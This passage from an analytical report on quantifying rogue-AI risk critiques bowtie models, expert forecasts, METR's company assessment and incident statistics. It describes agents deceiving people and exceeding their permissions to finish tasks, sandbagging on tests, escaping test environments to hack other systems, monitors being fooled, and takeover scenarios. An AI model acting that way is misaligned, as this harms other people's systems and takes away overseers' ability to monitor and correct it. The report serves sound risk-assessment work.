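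Adding the paths is correct only if no two threats can occur together, yet a deceptive system could also seek power and disable its off switch. The ranges also conflict with this assumption, because the highest values for the six threats add up to 128 percent, and in roughly one run in ten the sampled values would add up to more than 100 percent. The assumption has little effect on the final figure, since the OR formula would give about 12.2 percent if the threats were independent.

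Dependence between barriers matters far more. The study multiplies failure probabilities as though the barriers failed independently, but a system able to fool its monitors may also be able to fake the results of its corrigibility training. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the chance of all of them failing would equal the failure probability of the most reliable one. The probability for the deceptive-alignment path would rise from 2.7 to 9 percent, and the total from 12.4 to about 38 percent. The true probabilities likely lie between these extremes, but the study contains no information about where.

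The interval is narrow because the model draws all 23 inputs separately, so high draws for some cancel low draws for others and the total barely moves. It also draws a barrier separately each time it appears. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power each protect three paths, but a single run can treat alignment as strong on one path and weak on another. Drawing each repeated barrier once per run would widen the interval by only about a fifth, because the other inputs would still cancel out. But somebody pessimistic about one safeguard is usually pessimistic about the rest. Setting every input to its most favourable value gives 4 percent, and the least favourable values give 30 percent.

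The study's own sensitivity analysis also shows that the published 90 percent interval is a poor measure of how well the answer is known. Changing only the threat probabilities, all in the same direction, moves the result between 8.2 and 17.9 percent, well outside that interval. One expert range the study cites for loss of control over superintelligent systems runs from 10 to 80 percent.

The inputs are also weakly supported. For many of the barriers, the appendix says that no source gives the value and that the researchers inferred it. The 60 percent failure rate for containment is based partly on informal experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to talk another person into releasing it. Some threat probabilities are based partly on overall estimates of AI risk, including Carlsmith's, so the result's agreement with such estimates is unsurprising. A fifth of the total comes from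 people misusing an AI that does what they want, a case that most definitions of rogue AI exclude.

### What the severity score measures

The right side of the bowtie has six consequences, each with two or three mitigative barriers. The study reports an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, describes it as conditional on loss of control, and suggests that mitigation would work in most scenarios. Recomputing the score from the appendix contradicts this.

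| Consequence | Chance that every barrier fails | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Societal and economic breakdown | 27.5% | 7 | 1.93 |
| Resource shortages | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 39% | 9 | 3.51 |
| Marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction | 22.8% | 10 | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 27.5% | 10 | 2.75 |

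The products add up to 14.1, which is impossible for an average on a 10-point scale. This happens because one loss of control can have several consequences, and the stated formula adds their severities. The formula then multiplies the total by the probability of losing control, 0.128. The result is 1.80, close to the published 1.85, so the published score evidently already includes that probability.

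Most of the apparent mitigation therefore comes from the 87 percent chance that people never lose control. If they do lose it, and the consequences are independent, the study's figures imply about an 85 percent chance of at least one consequence with a severity of 7 or more. They also imply a probability of about 3 percent for marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction by 2070. The interval around the score, 1.75 to 1.96, is too narrow, because it allows a variation of only about 6 percent either way, while one factor in the formula varies by 12 percent.

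The corrected figures suggest that after a loss of control, at least one severe outcome usually occurs despite redundant infrastructure, rationing plans and emergency shutdown protocols. Taking 1.85 as the expected severity would instead suggest that these barriers already contain most of the harm. The study didn't test how much strengthening these mitigative barriers would help, because its sensitivity analysis covered only the left side of the bowtie.

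### SaferAI's method and its transfer to rogue AI

The most detailed method for quantifying AI risk comes from SaferAI, a research organisation, and was built around cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. Murray and colleagues set it out in December 2025 in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this produced 560 combinations, which the researchers cut down using historical data and plausibility.
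2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who do not use AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, which at present are mostly benchmark tests.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had a model that could complete benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
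6. Combine the answers through repeated random draws to get a distribution of annual harm.

In step 5, the experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. They also state how confident they are that the true value lies within the range they give. To check the review process in step 3, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer in a field with a long record of incidents.

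Murray and colleagues believe the method could also apply to loss of control. It would need changes at nearly every step. Instead of counting attackers, analysts would count AI systems with enough access to do damage, which developers could at least attempt. Dividing the event into stages would be harder. Cybersecurity analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that real attackers use, but Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent.

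Step 3 has no counterpart for rogue AI, because without AI the risk is zero. In the cyber models, experts adjust a known rate of attacks, but for rogue AI they would have to estimate the whole risk without a baseline. Step 4 also falls short, because benchmarks measure what a system can do, and the risk also depends on what it tends to do. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, judge tests of such tendencies too immature to supply reliable inputs. A system might also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that this would make the estimates from every risk model that used the results too low at the same time.

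The final step assumes that most inputs vary independently. Jackson and colleagues doubt this even for cyberattacks, because a model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at avoiding detection. The problem is worse for rogue AI, because a single system might carry out every stage. Modelling the links explicitly takes a lot of work, since ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and the 23 inputs on the left of the bowtie form 253. SaferAI has since taken a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

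### Many narrow questions or one direct question

SaferAI's method also prompted a dispute about whether breaking a risk down improves the estimate. One critic proposed showing experts everything known about a new AI model and asking them directly for the median annual damage. Experts can then allow for effects that a fixed chain of steps omits. For instance, if attacks become very profitable, more people will attempt them, but defenders will also spend more and the easiest targets will run out. The critic also distrusted agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the risk model, and the organisers' choice of that model hides the disagreement.

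SaferAI's researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer. With a broad question, each expert may have a different scenario in mind, so their answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the risk itself. The researchers also cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved estimates, but conceded that the results might not apply to AI. They added that defenders deciding what to strengthen need to know which stage of an attack contributes most to the risk, and they can't learn this from a single total.

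Murray and colleagues note that a detailed model will miss some real routes to success that experts might include instinctively when judging a whole stage. They also note that, when judging whole stages, experts may imagine different mechanisms for different stages, so that the combined estimate describes no coherent event. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised worried that added detail gives a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

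A survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a little evidence of how much the two approaches can differ. It asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, given that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their direct estimates averaged 23.2 percent, while multiplying their average answers to six narrower questions gave 18.7 percent. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. The direct estimates were higher by a quarter to a third, a small gap compared with the disagreement between individuals. The survey cannot show which approach is more accurate, because nobody knows the true probability.

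SaferAI's researchers would like to use both methods and compare the results, but had not yet done so because of the cost. This seems the best approach for rogue AI too. A large gap between the two answers would reveal a route or dependence missing from the model, or a misunderstood question.

### Long chains and missing routes

A long list of necessary conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. Six conditions that each have a 70 percent probability have a combined probability of 12 percent. Multiplying is valid if each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, but people find it hard to estimate that way. To estimate the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, an expert has to imagine a world in which developers have already deployed misaligned systems and those systems have already sought power on a large scale. Safeguards in that world are probably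 weaker than today's. An expert who pictures today's safeguards will give too low a figure, and repeating the mistake at several steps makes the product much too low.

The same technique can also produce high estimates. An analyst who believes that survival requires six things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, will calculate a 74 percent chance of disaster. In Carlsmith's model, humanity is safe if any one premise is false. Users of a software version of the model thought that this structure favoured optimism, and that a list of conditions for survival would favour pessimism just as much. An analyst can test an estimate by building the argument in both directions. If the two probabilities do not add up to roughly 100 percent, at least one chain contains a mistake.

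Chains also leave out alternative routes. ASI-PATH covers only superintelligence reached through self-improvement, and Carlsmith's chain covers only power-seeking by a particular kind of system. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* observes that people who fill in Carlsmith's chain tend to think about a single AGI, even though containing the first would not guarantee containing the next. Adding two independent routes, each with a probability of 3 percent, would raise Carlsmith's original estimate from 5.1 to about 10.7 percent. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term to an OR gate to account for unlisted causes. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity and say they do not claim to have included every path.

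For this reason, participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current models give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can still help a government decide which safeguards to fund first, because the model's ranking of safeguards may be right even if the total is wrong, but it cannot show that a risk is small enough to accept. A model that omits routes could still overestimate the total if the probabilities on its listed routes are too high.

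### Averaging over uncertain inputs

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* raises a different objection, about how analysts combine uncertain probabilities. For each of the six questions in the survey, the essay picks one respondent's answer at random, multiplies the six answers together, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the simulations give a risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent give a risk of 50 percent or more. The essay's headline figure is the geometric mean, 1.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the average answers.

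The results are lopsided because high answers cannot offset a low one when the probabilities are multiplied. If one step has a probability of 2 percent, the total cannot exceed 2 percent, even if every other step is certain. Six steps give six chances to draw such a low answer. The essay's technique comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to argue that the apparent absence of alien civilisations is not surprising.

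The results are lopsided, but the probability of a catastrophe is their ordinary average, not their geometric mean of 1.6 percent. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 30 percent. The geometric mean is 1.7 percent, but somebody who cannot find out which is true faces a risk of about 15 percent, the ordinary average, which is the figure to use in calculating expected loss. The same applies to the 5,000 simulations, whose ordinary average is roughly 15 percent or more. Very low results strongly affect the geometric mean, so one respondent who answers 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent can move it noticeably while hardly affecting the chance of disaster.

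Mixing answers from different people is also a problem when the answers are correlated, and the essay acknowledges that the technique is then "incredibly brittle". Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that containing a misaligned AI is hard. Random mixing breaks that link, so it produces too many results in which at least one step has a low probability and too few in which every step is likely. If such views are correlated, the ordinary average should be higher than 18.7 percent. The direct estimates, at 23.2 percent, are consistent with this but do not prove it.

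The essay's practical advice still holds. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth spending a lot to find out which, because a policy designed for a middling risk could be wasteful if the risk is low and badly inadequate if it is high. According to the essay, the chance that power-seeking AI would grow until it disempowered humanity is an especially informative step to study, because the answers sampled for it differ noticeably between simulations with a low overall risk and those with a high one. It was also the only step on which experts and non-experts disagreed strongly, with non-experts putting the chance at about even and experts at about three in four.

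### Losing control without a failure

All these models assume that a catastrophe begins with a failure at an identifiable point. Carlucci and colleagues argue, however, that people could lose control of AI systems while every safeguard works as designed. They used public documents to reconstruct the procedures of a typical AI company that uses its own coding agents internally. In this setting, they define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop AI's changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm.

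Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis to find instructions that are unsafe because of when or how somebody gives them. For example, a safety team might correctly order the shutdown of a harmful agent, but too late, because the alert sat in a queue or the decision needed several approvals. A fault tree could include "shutdown comes too late" as an event, but an analyst who listed only faulty parts would miss it because no component has failed.

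Another, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns that could weaken control:

- Safeguards drift together. Staff grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same amount of time.
- The company upgrades its AI model overnight, but its monitoring is still adjusted to the old one.
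- Code and tests written by the agent accumulate until they become the standard against which reviewers judge its new work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

The first pattern is especially damaging to a bowtie because it changes several failure probabilities at once. Suppose four barriers each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, so that all four fail in 1 case in 10,000. If pressure to work faster doubles each failure rate to 20 percent, all four fail in 16 cases in 10,000, even though nothing has happened that an investigator would record as a failure.

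Carlucci and colleagues conclude that step-by-step quantification currently fails for loss of control, and they decline to rank their own findings by likelihood or severity. They based those findings on descriptions of how companies intend to operate, and have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs in practice. Functional resonance analysis also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job properly, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that deliberately works around its safeguards, which is the defining case of a rogue AI.

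The two approaches are easier to combine than this suggests. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track how long it takes to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force. Analysts could use those measurements to update the failure probabilities in a bowtie as conditions change, instead of keeping them fixed. The slow erosion of control would still lack a clear starting event, but the model would at least show its barriers weakening.

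## What experts forecast and what has been observed

Besides breaking a catastrophe into steps, analysts can ask experts for an overall probability and study the smaller incidents that have already happened. The forecasts cover the whole path from an AI system's first misbehaviour to mass deaths, and they differ by factors of hundreds. The incidents give firmer evidence, but only about the start of that path, because none has come close to a catastrophe.

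### Two expert panels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The MIT-led team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

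The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from 24 AI risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

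The category closest to rogue AI is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", in which 125 of the experts claimed expertise. They gave it a 9 percent chance of catastrophe with mitigations, 8 points lower than under business as usual, which implies a business-as-usual figure of about 17 percent. The category is broader than rogue AI because it also covers AI systems that do not resist correction. The forecast for a related category, AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5 percent under business as usual. That category includes systems that spread copies of themselves, but also people who misuse AI to cause mass harm.

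These percentages cannot be added up. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. These risks may not be independent, because a single disaster could count under several categories. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It repeatedly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. That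 would be over 800 million deaths. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act before deaths reached that scale.

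LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031, which implies an overall probability of about 16 percent for the experts. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.5 percent by 2030, for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Its definition also allowed for intangible harms and losses that build up gradually, but the comparison suggests that different thresholds are not the main reason the Delphi figures are so high.

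### Experts and superforecasters

Experts and skilled forecasters have disagreed about AI extinction risk since at least 2022, when the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part from June to October. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. After these months of discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median for AI experts was about 3 percent, about eight times as high.

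The superforecasters are more optimistic than the experts about extreme outcomes, for which neither group has a track record. But in the 2026 LEAP survey, they thought an AI disaster with 50 deaths was more likely than the experts did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* compares the tournament forecasts with what happened on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI. Another of their forecasts can be checked in 2030. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

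LEAP forecasts may have the same bias. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. At a constant rate, this implies a chance of about 6 percent in the first year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations (Live Science, September 2026). One early success is only weak evidence of bias, but it is consistent with the tournament results.

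The LEAP experts think rapid progress is at least five times as dangerous as slow progress. So if they underestimate the chance of rapid progress, their overall estimate of the risk will be too low, even if they are right about how dangerous each scenario is.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) discusses a later study that compared a "concerned" group with a group of sceptics. The concerned group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Members of the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. More data about current AI models will not easily settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what counts as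 evidence.

### Hubinger's estimate

Hubinger was speaking "personally" when he estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that Coxon was concerned that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". But Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* notes that he called the risk from existing models "low". Almost all of the risk he estimated must therefore come from systems that nobody has built yet.

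Hubinger leads a team that studies the problem and can see models before the public does, so the estimate deserves attention. But it is far above the LEAP experts' median. Even with rapid AI progress, their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply only about a 2 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2036, a less extreme outcome than extinction.

Public estimates are also not a representative sample of opinion in the field. Journalists report the alarming ones, and researchers who think the risk is negligible have less reason to announce a number. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". If that is what Hubinger meant, the figure should not be used in a risk model as a measured failure rate.

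The next table puts the main forecasts on a common scale by assuming a constant hazard rate over each period.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, business as usual | Catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals | 5 years | about 17% | 3.7% |
| Delphi panel, pragmatic mitigations | Same | 5 years | 9% | 1.9% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | 10 years | over 10% | over 1% |
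| LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity | To 2030 | 1% | 0.2% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Same | To 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | about 3% | 0.04% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Same | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |

The highest rate is more than 700 times the lowest, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because the organisers asked about different events and in different ways.

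### How the question affects the answer

Small details of wording can decide whether an event counts. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people would have said that the government had restricted an AI model.

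Organisers can also misreport what they asked. In an earlier LEAP survey, experts were asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that a particular scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, and corrected the report after a reader objected. An expert who is certain that a scenario will not happen might still expect 23 percent of the panel to think it has.

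In the Delphi study, the anchors on the severity scale may have pushed the numbers up. The team first set the anchor for a financial catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that changing the anchors slightly could move individual risks above or below 10 percent. They also doubt that the anchors are equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

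The format probably affects the estimates too, because people who have to spread 100 points over five labelled boxes tend to put a few in each. That would help explain why every risk had at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, including categories such as exposure to toxic content. A few points that reflect the format and not a considered view would matter little for a risk rated at 50 percent, but could account for much of a 9 percent rating.

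The forecasts are also harder to compare because the Delphi figures are means, while the LEAP and tournament figures are medians. If nine experts say 1 percent and the tenth says 60 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 6.9 percent. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, so the two averages are likely to differ most there.

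The way experts were selected may also have biased the results. The Delphi team directly invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey, and recruited others through public self-nomination and professional networks. People who worry about AI risk are more likely to volunteer, and each expert rated only the fields they had chosen to specialise in. Saeri and colleagues raise both problems, and add that specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. But forecasters without technical knowledge may struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

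Forecasts also go out of date. One Delphi participant expected that by 2030 AI models might complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. By early 2026, METR had found AI agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. An expert who assumed the slower pace when rating the risk would probably rate it differently now.

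### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at the think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Some uncertainty comes from randomness, as in rolling a die, and some from ignorance, as in not knowing what is on the die's faces. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from randomness.

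His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. There are at least three reasonable answers to a question about rolling a star:

- The evidence guarantees only one star among six sides, so the **Belief** in a star is 1/6, or 17 percent.
- Two sides are certainly blank, but the other four could all have stars, so the **Plausibility** of a star is 4/6, or 67 percent.
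- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a natural estimate of the **probability** is 1/3, or 33 percent.

To apply this to AI, an expert divides their judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. The probability is C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

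The same probability can therefore represent very different states of knowledge. The concerned group's 25 percent could mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance (I = 0), which gives a Plausibility of 25 percent as well. It could also mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. In that case the expert has almost no evidence either way, and the Plausibility is 99.7 percent.

The two experts' probabilities respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a study gives a small amount of evidence against catastrophe, equivalent to N = 0.003 with the rest ignorance. Under Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such judgements, the first expert's probability stays at about 25 percent, while the second expert's falls to 14 percent. A government that bases a long-term policy on a figure of 25 percent needs to know how easily new evidence could change it.

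The method has its own drawbacks. Lohn combines the views of two imaginary experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident that a catastrophe will happen. If they assign the remaining percentage to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule used to combine their views. Lohn concedes that the available rules can give "strange and varied outcomes", and that putting a number on Belief is as speculative as putting one on probability. Plausibility is also close to 100 percent for almost any disaster that nobody understands, so it is a poor guide to which disaster to prepare for first. Planners also still need a probability to calculate an expected loss.

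Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for the probability of an event, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This approach avoids most of these problems. For rogue AI, the evidence is stronger for some steps on the path to a catastrophe than for others. There is now a fair amount of evidence that AI agents exceed their permissions, but very little about what would happen if a capable agent did so on a large scale.

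### METR's study of four AI companies

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they use AI agents in their own work. METR examined whole companies, whereas most earlier assessments examined a single model at its public release, because an agent used inside a developer could cause harm before the public has access to it.

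The researchers asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether existing safeguards would stop them. They concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. But they also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

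METR measured the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies use agents. The agents were strong at software engineering but much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a large, lasting rogue deployment would need.

METR drew its evidence on motive from incidents that the companies had published or privately reported, and from cheating in its own tests. The researchers scored each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permissions and what it did to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. "Motive" therefore has a fairly limited meaning here, since an agent might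 start a rogue deployment only because it helps with a task.

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The most capable models need to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so a company can read the equivalent of those notes. METR concluded that disabling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

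These findings bear on both the frequency of incidents, f, and the escalation probability, v. They suggest that small rogue deployments could already happen, and that v was low for the agents METR studied, provided that the company noticed and responded. METR's conclusion is less reassuring about a small deployment that nobody is looking for, because an investigation starts only when somebody suspects something.

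The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". Developers have released stronger models since March 2026, so a new assessment would have to check whether the finding still holds.

### Agents that left their test environments

During 2026, AI agents reached systems they were not supposed to. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies. Scientific American described a similar case from outside the companies, a UK safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

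These incidents show that a test environment can fail as a barrier and that the consequences can reach other people's computers. Before 2026, an analyst drawing a bowtie diagram had to justify a failure probability for containment largely with argument and informal experiments. Analysts can now examine real failures, although the number of failures alone does not give the probability.

The cases are consistent with METR's finding that agents overreach to complete tasks, but they do not show that escape was itself a goal. An agent that overreaches to complete a task may stop when the task is finished, while one with the goal of staying free would have a reason to continue.

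Tests also differ from ordinary use. Evaluators often choose unusually hard tasks and may remove restrictions to find out what a model can do, which makes incidents more likely. They also watch more closely than most customers would, so they are more likely to notice incidents. The rate of escapes in tests could be higher or lower than in everyday use.

### From incident counts to risk

Incident reports are most useful for estimating f. To turn them into a rate, an analyst needs to know how many agents were running, for how long, and what share of incidents anyone detected. Public disclosures rarely include all of this, and they are incomplete, as the private reports to METR show.

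Suppose a group of companies records 20 incidents in a year. Given chance variation alone, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 31 a year. If monitors catch only half of all incidents, the range doubles to about 24 to 62. Even that range is far narrower than the range of expert forecasts, and better monitoring would narrow it further.

The estimate also has to be updated as usage grows. If there are two incidents per million tasks and agents carry out 10 million tasks a year, f is 20. If companies then run 50 million tasks a year at the same incident rate, f rises to 100. Making each agent safer may not reduce the total number of incidents if usage grows faster than the incident rate falls.

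The same records give very little information about v, the escalation probability. As with years free of catastrophe, a run of n harmless incidents gives only an upper bound, about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. One hundred harmless incidents therefore rule out only values of v above about 3 percent. At 20 incidents a year, even a v of 1 percent would mean a catastrophe about every five years.

The expert forecasts imply much lower values of v than that. With 20 incidents a year, the Delphi panel's 17 percent over five years corresponds to an escalation probability of about 1 in 540. The LEAP experts' 1 percent by 2030, under rapid progress, corresponds to about 1 in 9,000, even if every catastrophe they had in mind began with a rogue AI. To rule out the Delphi figure with 95 percent confidence, analysts would need about 1,600 incidents without a catastrophe, which would take 80 years at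 that rate. Ruling out the LEAP figure would take 27,000 incidents. Long before then, the agents would have changed too much for the early incidents to be relevant.

Observation is more informative about the first stages of escalation. Companies can record how long each incident went unnoticed, whether the agent reached outside systems, and whether it stopped when told to. If 10 of 100 incidents went unnoticed for more than a day, that is usable evidence about one barrier, detection. There are no recorded cases of the later stages, such as an agent surviving a determined shutdown effort or causing mass deaths. Averages from the early stages could also mislead, because a system trying to stay hidden would be missing from the records for as long as it succeeded.

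Exercises can fill some of the gap. METR's researcher tested Anthropic's monitors by imitating a hostile model. Companies could extend this by planting a harmless rogue deployment and measuring how long their staff take to find it and shut it down. Repeated exercises would give failure rates for detection and shutdown against a human adversary, though a future AI system might be better or worse at hiding than a person.

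## How much harm a rogue AI could do

The forecasts and incident records mostly concern how often AI systems act outside human control and how likely that is to end in catastrophe. The basic risk equation also requires an estimate of the loss, L. A single figure for L combines how many people suffer, how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it, all of which can differ widely between scenarios. A rogue AI that froze payment systems for a week would affect billions of people, most of whom would soon recover. An engineered pandemic could kill 100 million people and still leave the survivors able to rebuild. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision, perhaps nobody would die, but people would never regain control.

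Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether society can recover from it. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and a society that has not recovered by a given date may do so later. If the evidence supports only "no recovery within 50 years," an analyst should report that rather than call the loss permanent. By contrast, the bowtie study's severity score put infrastructure collapse and extinction on the same 10-point scale.

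### How many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Greenblatt attributes 15 of those 25 percentage points to AI systems expanding their industry so fast that they destroy the conditions people need to live. In most cases, Greenblatt expects some people to survive, because keeping them alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. AI systems that cared even slightly about humans might therefore do it.

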